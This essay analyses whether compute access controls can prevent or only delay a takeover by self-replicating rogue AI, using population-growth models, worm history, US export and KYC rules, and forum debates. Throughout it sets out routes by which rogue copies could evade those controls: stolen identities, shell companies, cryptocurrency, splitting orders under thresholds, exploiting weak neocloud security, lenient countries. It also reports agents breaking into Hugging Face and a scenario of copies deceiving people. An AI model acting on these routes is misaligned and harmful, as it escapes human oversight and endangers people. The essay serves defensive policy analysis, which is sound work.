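# Can compute access controls prevent a takeover by rogue AI, or only delay it?

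## What the controls are and what they are meant to stop

Compute access controls are rules and security measures that limit who can use the hardware that AI models run on. Most of that hardware is in data centers, and developers usually rent it from large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, or from neoclouds, which are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Governments adopted access controls mainly to keep advanced computing away from foreign militaries. AI safety researchers also see them as a way to deny hardware to rogue AI, meaning systems that no person or organization controls and that can make more copies of themselves.

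The fear is that a population of rogue AI copies could grow large enough to carry out a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot reverse. Access controls might prevent this or only delay it. The arguments for both views start from the fact that an AI model is easy to copy and expensive to run.

### Why every copy needs compute

A model that isn't running is a file of weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and anyone with enough disk space can copy it. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more AI chips. The chips generate text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needs two data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. It performs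 about 140 billion operations per token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory they need.

A model also needs a scaffolding program to act in the world. This is ordinary software that passes text between the model and a computer. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes out its reasoning and picks one. The scaffolding executes that action, adds the result to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. An agent repeats this hundreds of times during a long task, and each repetition uses chip time.

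Here a "copy" means one running instance of a model. Several copies can share one loaded set of weights, which is how a chatbot company serves many users from the same machines. Each copy still needs memory for its own history and a share of the processing. Once the chips are full, doubling the number of copies without adding hardware makes each one run at half the speed. Compute therefore looks like a promising place to intervene, because a rogue AI could spread its weights with very little effort but would still need more hardware to do more work.

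### The stages of replication

The standard account of how an AI system might sustain itself comes from the same 2023 report, by researchers at METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities. The report calls the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and says that a system has it to the extent that it can do four things on its own: make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Later experimenters adopted the framework, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) credits METR with it.

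Dividing replication into stages makes access controls easier to judge. The system must obtain the weights, obtain compute, start a copy on that compute, and keep the copy running despite crashes, unpaid bills and people trying to shut it down. The new copy can then repeat the process.

Obtaining the weights may be the easiest part or the hardest, depending on the model. Leading developers guard their weights, but anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left theft of weights out of their definition because they wanted a measure of risk that would still hold after a leak. Their threshold therefore assumes that the AI already has the weights.

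They also tested four agents built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The twelve tasks included several steps in replication, such as setting up an open-source model on a rented Amazon server and writing a script to restart an agent whenever its machine restarted. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of replicating in the wild. The models date from early 2023, so the results don't show what current models can do.

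One detail of the setup is still relevant. The agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so for most tasks the researchers gave them the credentials. The agent in the server task started with a working Amazon account. When one browsing session ran into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell humans from bots), the human overseer ended the session. The tests therefore measured whether an agent could use rented compute, but mostly not whether it could get a provider to accept it as a customer, which is what access controls depend on.

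### Where each control acts

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a provider to verify who its customer is. It applies at the second stage, when someone tries to obtain compute. The idea comes from banking, and the fullest early version for AI is in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They suggested that providers collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors, a tax number, and government identification for the people who really own or control the customer, then check these against official registries. An AI system has no passport and cannot register a company in its own name, so it would need a stolen identity, a willing human or a shell company to pass.

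People have long found ways around banks' customer checks. Shell companies hid their real owners, which made enforcement difficult for the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, so it required companies to report who controls them. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their own reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasive behavior by customers. The existence of a know-your-customer (KYC) rule is therefore weak evidence that an impostor would be caught.

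Usage monitoring covers customers after the provider has accepted them. It can catch a population of rogue AI copies while they are running or trying to obtain more compute. Providers already have some of the data, since they bill by the chip-hour and know what kind of cluster each customer ordered. They can compare this with the customer's stated purpose and investigate a sudden jump in usage. They see much less of what the chips are computing. Many providers promise privacy, and some sell "confidential compute" that makes it technically impossible for them to inspect a customer's data. In the billing records, a rogue copy earning money from online freelance work could look a lot like a small business running a chatbot.

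A provider's power to cut off a customer targets the last stage, in which the copy has to be kept running. This power is the main advantage of controlling rented compute over controlling chip sales, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad. But the provider has to know which account to close, and closing it stops only the copies running there, not any weights stored elsewhere. Whether a government could order such a shutdown is a separate legal question.

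These three controls all assume that the AI arrives as a customer. The fourth, data-center security, deals with the case where it breaks in. Good security stops an intruder from taking weights off a developer's servers, and from running copies on machines that somebody else is paying for. Egan and Heim mentioned this only briefly, saying that the cybersecurity promises AI developers had made to the White House would need to extend to compute providers to be effective. It deserves more attention in the case of rogue AI, because a strict identity check achieves little if the system can get in through a software flaw. None of the four controls would stop an AI from running on a suitable computer that an accomplice already owns.

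### What the 2023 proposal was for

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with human customers training powerful new models, especially Chinese firms that could rent American chips they were not allowed to buy. They proposed that KYC duties begin when total computation reached about the level used to train GPT-4, which they estimated had cost $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time, which they saw as an advantage because the burden would fall on companies able to bear it.

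The same threshold leaves a serious gap for rogue AI. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 25 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,850 chips continuously for a year. The comparison is rough, because newer chips do more operations per hour and would reach the threshold sooner. Still, a sizable population of AI copies could run for months before the checks applied to it, and longer if it divided its orders among several providers. The paper compares this kind of splitting to structuring, in which bank customers break up their deposits to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit. A developer could break up a training run in the same way. The paper proposes that providers share information to prevent this, but warns that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing. Splitting would be even easier for AI copies, because they can work separately, while the parts of a training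 run generally cannot.

The paper mentions the rogue case in a footnote, which describes a model behaving like a computer worm and seeking more compute "for self-replication". The footnote recommends making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Another footnote excludes inference, or running finished models, from the discussion, but inference is most of what a population of rogue AIs would do. Covering inference would require a much lower threshold and therefore checks on far more customers, the burden the authors had tried to avoid.

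### US law as of December 2026

The United States has no general KYC duty in force for cloud providers, only a proposed one. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the draft three years later as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft would also bind foreign resellers of American cloud services, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains. A second part would make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could serve malicious ends. A third would give the Secretary of Commerce something close to a legal cut-off power, by allowing "special measures" that ban or restrict particular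 foreign accounts.

The draft has stalled since then. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule paired with it. Both records date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and no final rule or formal withdrawal has surfaced since. The legal basis for the identity checks remains in place. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) on the underlying national emergency lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under it. The training reports were based on a different order, from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

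Even if Commerce finished the rule, it would cover only foreign customers. A rogue system using a stolen American identity would pass as a domestic customer. It could also use providers outside the United States. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, a response from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but urged Commerce to delay monitoring AI training until allies had adopted matching rules.

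Commerce did finish an export rule in November 2026. The Bureau had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to China required a license. The new rule, in force since November 19, narrows that gap. Under the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, and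 the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The rule contains the nearest thing to cloud KYC now in force. Data centers must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", according to the rule text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). They have to ask whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls the customer, so a Delaware shell company with no such ties raises no flag, whether a person or an AI is operating it.

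"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Those chips could form 380 pairs, each holding the 70-billion-weight model described above and running several copies that share its weights. The limit makes sense for stopping a foreign company from training a leading model, but a young population of rogue AIs could grow considerably without reaching it.

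Neither of the two relevant bills in Congress has become law. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreign entities to have an export license before using controlled technology over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August. The less strict Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Of all these measures, it may fit the case of a rogue AI best, because a provider could act on odd behavior without first establishing that the customer was Chinese. But its sponsors were also thinking of China, and reporting would be voluntary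 and depend on someone noticing the misuse.

### Two goals, two standards of success

People who favor access controls against rogue AI may want either of two things from them. One is time, in which case the controls succeed if a rogue population reaches a dangerous size later than it otherwise would and people can do something useful in the interval. The most important part of that interval is the response window, the time between detecting the population and its becoming dangerous. Controls that add six months to the window succeed if defenders can find and shut down the copies in that time, but are much less useful if defenders are no better placed by the end of it.

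The other goal, preventing a takeover altogether, is far stricter. The population must never become large enough to make takeover possible, however long it keeps trying and however much the models behind it improve. Kinniment and colleagues urged people to consider what a system might accomplish "with years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies", and prevention has to hold over that kind of span. Controls could achieve this through eradication, which means removing every copy with no regrowth, or through a lasting shortage of compute that keeps any surviving population small. Controls that block nineteen out of twenty attempts to rent hardware could delay a takeover for a long time, but they prevent one only if the attempts that succeed never let the population grow large enough.

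## How growth, removal and a ceiling separate delay from prevention

A rogue population may still grow if one in twenty of its attempts to obtain compute succeeds, depending on how long its existing copies last. It grows when the average copy starts more than one new copy before someone shuts it down or its money runs out, and it shrinks when the average is below one. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections, and computer scientists have applied it to viruses and worms since 1991, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues note in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). Simple algebra can show whether access controls only delay a rogue population or keep it from becoming dangerous.

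### Growth against removal

Let N be the number of running copies. Each day the population gains new copies equal to some fraction g of N, the growth rate, and loses a fraction r, the removal rate. The change in N per day, which mathematicians write as dN/dt, is then

dN/dt = (g − r)N

With g at 0.14 and r at 0.07, a population of 1,000 gains about 140 copies a day and loses about 70. A population of 10,000 gains and loses ten times as many, so growth is exponential. N doubles every 0.69/(g − r) days, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. When r is larger than g, N halves at regular intervals until no copies are left.

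In *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), Crawley and Tanaka apply this equation to AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. They split the growth rate g into the probability q that an attempt to add agents succeeds, the number κ (kappa) that a success adds, and the time τ (tau) that an attempt takes, so that g = κq/τ. They call this a toy theory and don't claim that it gives precise predictions. The split is still useful because different access controls act on different parts. Identity checks lower the chance of success and can also slow each attempt, while a spending limit on new accounts lowers the number of agents each success can add.

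Suppose controls block 19 out of 20 attempts, and every copy makes one attempt a day and gains one new copy when it succeeds. Then g is 0.05, and without removal the population doubles every two weeks. If defenders shut down 7 percent of the copies each day, the population shrinks. But if every success opens an account large enough for ten new copies, g is 0.5, and the population doubles in less than two days despite the same removal. The share of attempts that a control blocks is therefore hard to interpret without the other numbers.

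### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a population starts with 100 copies and becomes dangerous at 1,000,000, which takes 13.3 doublings. If it doubles every 5 days, it reaches that size on day 66. If access controls lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, it still reaches that size, but on day 266.

Now suppose defenders remove copies at a rate that would halve the population every 10 days if no new copies appeared. The fast population still grows, but it doubles every 10 days and reaches a million on day 133. The slow population halves every 20 days, and by day 133 only about one copy is left on average. Without removal, the access controls delay the dangerous population size by 200 days, but with removal, the same controls prevent the population from ever reaching that size.

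| Doubling time from growth alone | Time from 100 to 1,000,000 copies, no removal | Same, with removal that alone would halve the population every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 66 days | 133 days |
| 8 days | 106 days | 532 days |
| 9 days | 120 days | 1,196 days |
| 10 days | 133 days | Never (stays at 100) |
| 20 days | 266 days | Never (halves every 20 days) |

Slowing the doubling time from 8 to 9 days adds 13 days of delay without removal and almost two years with it. When growth and removal nearly cancel, small improvements in access controls matter a great deal. Small errors matter just as much, and correcting the doubling time by a day or two could change a forecast from extinction to growth.

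The same split appears in research on worms, which are programs that spread between computers without human help. Moore and colleagues observed that some combinations of defenses stop a worm indefinitely and others only slow it. Throttling, which limits how often each computer can contact new ones, could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer used it, but the worm would still spread exponentially.

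They also simulated a worm similar to Code Red, which spread across the internet in July 2001. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines, and the defense blocked all traffic from each infected machine a fixed time after its infection. When that time was less than 20 minutes, the defense held infections to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours. An infected machine needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim. With any longer reaction time, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine.

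### Adding a ceiling

Exponential growth can't continue once a population has used most of the compute within its reach. Let K be the ceiling, the largest population that this compute can support. The equation becomes

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − rN

The factor (1 − N/K) is the share of the reachable compute that is still free. It is close to 1 while N is small, so it hardly changes early growth, and it falls toward zero as copies fill the hardware. If g is larger than r, the population levels off where gains equal losses, at

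N = K(1 − r/g)

If g is smaller than r, the population dies out as before. Epidemiologists call this the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, because people who recover can catch the infection again. *Epidemic Size in the SIS Model of Endemic Infections* (2007) gives the same plateau and threshold, with the number of people in place of K. A server that defenders have cleared is like a recovered patient, because a rogue copy can use it again unless someone has closed the way in.

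For the fast population in the example, r is half of g, so the population levels off at half of the ceiling. If K is 10 million, it passes a million on day 136 instead of day 133 and levels off at 5 million. If K is 1 million, it levels off at 500,000, below the dangerous size, but defenders never eradicate it. The ceiling barely delays growth until the population is close to it, and then it can stop growth permanently.

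Removal also makes a given ceiling more effective. Without removal, K has to be below a million to keep the population below a million. When r is half of g, K can be as high as 2 million, and when r is nine-tenths of g, it can be as high as 10 million.

The growth part of the equation is a good first approximation of the Code Red outbreak. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to hourly counts of the worm's probes at one organization. Early on, each infected server compromised about 1.8 others per hour, so the number infected doubled roughly every 23 minutes. Growth levelled off as the worm ran out of vulnerable servers. Their version assumed a fixed pool of targets and no removal, which was reasonable for an outbreak that lasted less than a day.

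When the worm reappeared on August 1, its growth rate was only about 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. The repairs lowered the ceiling, and they also slowed growth because a worm that picks targets at random takes longer to find a vulnerable server when fewer remain. Scarce compute could have both effects on rogue AI by making each attempt to rent or seize hardware less likely to succeed.

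Older computer viruses, which mostly spread on diskettes, are a better test of the full equation because people removed them while they spread. *Computer Viruses* (1995), by White, Kephart and Chess, drew on six years of infection records from several hundred thousand PCs. Successful viruses became more common over months or years and then levelled off, as the SIS model predicts.

Some of these viruses later declined, mainly because the environment they spread in changed. Antivirus software was not the main reason, since it could already detect all the common ones before they declined. The Brain virus needed people to start their PCs from diskettes, and it faded when hard disks made that rare, which lowered g in the equation. Viruses that infected program files declined as Windows became popular, because Windows often failed to start on an infected machine and the owner had to clean it up,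 which raised r. Nobody designed either change as a defense. This is mildly encouraging for access controls, which also change the environment in which copies have to spread. But an AI system might adapt to such a change, which the viruses couldn't do.

A single large clean-up lowers N but leaves g, r and K unchanged. Unless it removes every copy, the population grows back to the same plateau. This may be what happened to Mozi, a network of hijacked routers and other household devices. In late 2023 somebody sent out an update that disabled the malware on infected devices. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with around 17,000 in a count from 2022, although Mozi's makers had apparently abandoned it.

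### Three positions on access controls

People who think access controls can only buy time expect them to lower the growth rate, g, but not below the removal rate, r. They also expect the ceiling to be too high to prevent a takeover. If defenders remove almost nothing, they are right about any control that acts only on growth, because almost any growth rate above zero will exceed r. Identity checks and data-center security mainly act on growth. Usage monitoring and cut-off powers can also raise r.

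A second position is that a low ceiling (K) would keep the population of rogue AI copies small even if defenders never found any of them. But K would have to stay low while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing.

According to the third position, r decides the outcome. Slower growth still helps because it lowers the removal rate defenders need. They need to remove copies at a rate of about 14 percent a day if the population doubles every 5 days, and about 3.5 percent a day if it doubles every 20 days.

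Past clean-ups of infected PCs were much slower than that. In 2009 an industry group cut off most machines infected with the Conficker worm from the worm's makers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected six years later. In the median country the number fell by 37 percent a year, halving about every 18 months. Any population that doubled in less time than that would still grow if removal were equally slow. Conficker is a pessimistic comparison for rented compute, though, because owners had to clean their machines one by one, whereas a cloud provider can close an account itself.

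### What the equations leave out

The equations treat all copies as interchangeable. If one of the 100 copies in the slow population instead runs where defenders can't reach it, the total still falls to about 20 after 66 days, which would look like success. But by then half of the remaining copies descend from the hidden one, and these keep doubling every 20 days until they reach a million, 13 months from the start.

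Removal itself favors such copies. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this to drug treatment that clears susceptible germs and leaves resistant strains to start later infections. If copies can modify their successors, r may fall over time even when defenders work as hard as before. Cadotte also constructs an example in which two lineages that would each die out alone grow when both are present, because each raises the other's reproduction rate.

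Even the definition of a copy may be too narrow. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model hosted elsewhere, so they can spread without moving any weights. The ceiling on their numbers would depend partly on their access to models that other people run.

The basic SIS model also assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to infect any other. Real networks have a few hubs with very many connections, and in some idealized networks of this kind the threshold disappears, so a virus can persist however slowly it spreads. *Networking* (2011) credits the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani with linking this to the long survival of computer viruses at low levels. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the simple model can match this pattern only if the spreading rate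 is almost exactly at the threshold. A rogue population might have hubs too, such as a few copies with unusually good access to compute. Defenders who shut down many ordinary copies could then make less progress than they would expect from the number removed.

Extinction is also more final in the model than it would be in practice. Stored weights don't count toward N, but they can restart a population after the last running copy is gone. Code Red survived its built-in stopping date because some infected machines had their clocks set wrong. *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024) examines an SIS model with an outside source of infection, such as animals that carry a disease. The infection can then always return, and the system settles into a long-run pattern of ups and downs.

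New escapes have a similar effect. Cadotte shows that a steady flow of them can keep a population constant even though every lineage is shrinking, and that a growing flow can make it grow. If ten new copies escaped every day, the slow population in the example would settle at about 290 copies instead of dying out.

Growth may also come in jumps. Theft of a large cluster could multiply the population overnight, and a tenfold jump would save the fast population 33 days of growth. Such a jump could matter more if copies work better in large groups. In a second version of their model, Crawley and Tanaka let the chance of success rise with the number of cooperating agents. The population then declines below a critical size and grows above it. With one set of assumed parameters, a group of 16 agents shrinks and a group larger than about 463 grows. A sudden theft could therefore push a declining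 population past the critical size. Defenders could also use this threshold, since pushing the population below it would be enough to start a decline.

Chance adds more uncertainty, especially when a population is small. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the same worm. After four hours it had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80 percent in a fast outbreak at the 95th percentile. White and colleagues point out that a virus that spreads faster than people remove it may still die out early by chance.

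The dangerous size is a guess. If a thousand copies were enough, the fast population would reach that size from 100 in 33 days despite removal. The slow population would shrink, but before disappearing it would still do about 2,900 copy-days of work, equivalent to eight copies working for a year. That might be enough for a serious cyberattack.

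## The case that access controls can only buy time

People who think access controls can only buy time doubt that anyone could keep a rogue AI population's growth below the removal rate for long. No set of controls covers all hardware, AI models keep improving, and governments don't all enforce the same rules.

### Moving to hardware the controls miss

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule binds only the companies that a government can regulate, so a rogue AI that fails the check can look for compute elsewhere. According to this displacement argument, the rule may change where copies of the AI run more than how many there are.

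SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found AI chips widely available from more than 100 neoclouds and large cloud providers when it began rating them in 2025. One provider in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a later edition of the ratings, accepted cryptocurrency and had a new H100 running in under 25 seconds. Paying in cryptocurrency removes the customer's bank from the transaction, along with any checks the bank would have made, though the provider may still check the customer's identity.

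Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI's former chief scientist, warned in 2026 that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves there. The warning, reported in MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, also cites the investor Sarah Guo's observation that many kinds of startups are turning into neoclouds. These newcomers probably have little experience protecting other people's hardware.

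We can only forecast what rogue agents will do next, but there is good evidence that neocloud security is weak. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that SemiAnalysis ran between April and July on 32 clusters from 25 providers. The flaws the testers found were already public, some of them for more than three years. On some clusters, the testers could see information about other customers or read their data. In the worst case, they could run programs on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. To run at somebody else's expense, a rogue copy would need much the same ability. The providers fixed the flaws before publication, but the team knew of only one neocloud that pays outsiders to report such problems.

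A rogue AI could also use stolen access to an account that has already passed every check. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists breaches from the weeks before November 30 at the AI hosting companies Lightning AI and Fireworks, among others. Two other companies, Railway and OpenCode, lost their users' API keys, which are codes that let a program use an online service at the account holder's expense. Whoever was responsible, an identity check at sign-up does not stop a thief who later uses a valid key.

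In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an agent could arrange to run on outside hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding from the people who do. Then, he says, there would be "no one to turn you off". This is a slight overstatement, since the provider could still close the account. But the provider would first have to identify the account, and the developer could no longer stop the agent by shutting down its own machines.

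### The dispute over eight-chip machines

The most direct debate about locking down paid access to compute took place on the forum LessWrong. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, May 31, 2024) warned that the world was approaching a point of no return. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has since left OpenAI, found the threat much less compelling. In a reply collected in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Ngo described rogue agents that get money through crime and then buy compute legitimately. Ngo wrote that the crimes would be hard to stop, but that paying for compute would be "relatively easy to stop". Ngo also argued that agents with more labor available to them would be easier to detect and shut down.

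Defenders would have to shut out people who buy or rent machines with eight H100 chips, a common unit of AI hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought this could be quite difficult. Another commenter reported having rented three such machines the week before without any know-your-customer (KYC) check.

Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a capable model might fill 5 terabytes, even when compressed to four bits per weight. An eight-chip machine has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model would need 8 to 12 machines, or 64 to 96 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the chips would cost between about $3,100 and $4,600 a day, and many copies of the model could share them. Even 96 chips are about an eighth of the 760 H100s at which the US export rule of November 2026 starts to apply.

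The machines might not need the very fast connections of a purpose-built AI cluster, either. When several machines share one model, each passes only a small set of intermediate results to the next for every token. A reply in the thread estimated that if a model with about 10 trillion weights were spread over 20 machines with ordinary data-center connections of one gigabyte per second, the chips would run at roughly 20 to 25 percent of their capacity. The commenter called this borderline but probably workable, and warned that some other designs would do much worse. If the estimate is right, a control that covers only large, tightly connected clusters would miss a population of rogue AIs renting ordinary machines.

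Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's 2023 report on autonomous replication, extended the argument beyond rented chips. He pointed to untracked chips all over the world, including gaming cards, which people could buy or rent "from tons of different places" with minimal checks. An AI could recruit people to buy chips in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up a sham startup as the buyer. If it could do all of this, Wijk thought, keeping it from getting any chips would take a crazy amount of effort.

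But Wijk conceded that the world could probably shut rogue AI out of most of the chip supply, and that the AI's position would get worse as people handled new and better chips with increasing care. Wijk claimed only that rogue AI of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, not that these skills were enough for a takeover.

Ngo and Wijk therefore disagree less than they seem to, because stopping most purchases can be feasible even when stopping all of them is not. If both are right, access controls would leave a small population of rogue AIs that survives but can't grow much, which is a better result than delay. Greenblatt's doubt is a more serious problem for the controls, because it concerns standard machines that many legitimate customers rent. His doubt still holds, since the United States has no general KYC duty for cloud providers.

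### Checks designed for weaker models

Even if defenders kept current models from using the eight-chip machines, later models might still gain access. Passing a KYC check depends partly on skill, because the applicant has to produce convincing documents, answer questions and find people willing to help. METR's agents often failed to open online accounts at all in 2023, but that result is a poor guide to what a model can do three years later.

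A fairly small change in a check's failure rate can determine whether the population of copies shrinks or grows. In the earlier example, with one new copy per success and 7 percent daily removal, a check that blocks 95 percent of attempts makes the population shrink by about 2 percent a day. If a better model gets through 10 percent of the time, the population instead grows by 3 percent a day, from 100 copies to a million in about ten months.

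The best-known forecast of rapidly rising AI ability comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, he called on the AI industry to slow down. He warned about a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Within a year, and perhaps within six months, he wrote, such agents might be able to seize the whole internet "with a persistent botnet" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls through malware. According to ABC News, Amodei thought such an attack could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

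Identity checks would be irrelevant to a population like this, because a botnet takes over other people's machines and never has to apply for an account. Amodei proposed slowing the development of more capable models, which makes sense if he doesn't expect existing defenses to hold. But the forecast's deadline falls between March and September 2027, so events have not yet confirmed or refuted it.

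Some experts point to weak security in the summer's incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what their training rewarded, and that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, blamed the Hugging Face hack on negligence, not an unusually capable AI. This is partly good news for access controls, because ordinary precautions might have stopped those agents. But the SemiAnalysis tests suggest that lax security is also common at the neoclouds, where rogue copies would try to run.

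The claim that models are getting better at breaking in has firmer support than Amodei's dates. In August, Nanos and colleagues reported that open-weight models were improving on several cybersecurity benchmarks, which matters because developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They also looked for signs of AI in public counts of software flaws and mostly found none. By November 30, they were writing about rising counts and "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity".

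Greater ability helps an AI pass some checks more than others, though. A better model can forge a more convincing letter, but if a provider insists on meeting a company director in person, the AI has to recruit someone to pose as one. More persuasive models may find recruiting easier, but any recruit could go to the police. In-person checks are slow and expensive, and providers would be reluctant to impose them on everyone who rents a few machines.

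### One country may be enough

Wijk also doubted that strict countries could make up for lenient ones. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated or bought up the most suitable gaming cards, a rogue AI could still get hardware in a country with looser rules. Such a country might keep its rules loose to attract AI developers frustrated by restrictions elsewhere. Segerie argued that removing a replicating AI everywhere would cost far too much, and that it would need to persist in only one place to spread again. Segerie therefore wanted an international nonproliferation treaty.

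Even the stalled US rule would not cover most foreign providers. A population of rogue AIs can keep growing in one country while it dies out everywhere else, as in the earlier example of one hidden copy.

The number of copies of a rogue AI that a lenient country could host depends on the hardware there. Ten thousand data-center chips would make 5,000 pairs, each able to hold a 70-billion-weight model. Assuming 20 copies per pair, they would support 100,000 copies. That is a serious problem, but it is a tenth of the million copies used as the danger level in the worked example. A lenient country with few chips is therefore a refuge for a rogue AI. Such a country opens a path to takeover if it has a great many chips, or if copies sheltering there can keep renting or breaking into hardware abroad.

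### The Rogue Replication scenario

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a detailed 2025 forecast posted on LessWrong, combines these arguments into one story. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about the race to build superhuman AI. In this version, in early 2026, a developer builds the first model that can replicate without human control. The first wave of rogue AI begins about six months later, when somebody releases the weights of a capable enough model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release copies with cryptocurrency to get them started. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026 and about 1 million in early 2027.

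Most of these copies aren't attempting a takeover. In November, 70 percent are earning money, often for the people who launched them, and another 20 percent are waging cyberwarfare with government resources. Only 3 percent have destructive goals. Some are rogue only in a loose sense, since they still follow a human's instructions, although nobody can control what they do.

In the scenario, governments try access controls, but the population of rogue AI copies keeps growing. Shutting down most data centers would do too much economic damage, so officials develop systems to monitor compute and go after the most harmful copies first. In early 2027 they require cloud providers to carry out very thorough know-your-customer checks. The copies get around these by hacking, stealing identities, and paying or deceiving people. According to the scenario, most of the obstacles were "developed with less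 capable models in mind".

The other arguments leave out the incentives of cloud providers, which in the scenario make money from rogue customers and oppose the new checks. Earlier in the year, one provider notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency and realizes that a very capable AI may be behind them. It expects that reporting this would lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model's weights and sells access to them. Usage monitoring detects the suspicious accounts in this case but makes the situation worse. A real monitoring rule would need to penalize providers for staying silent, or pay them for reporting, to avoid the same result.

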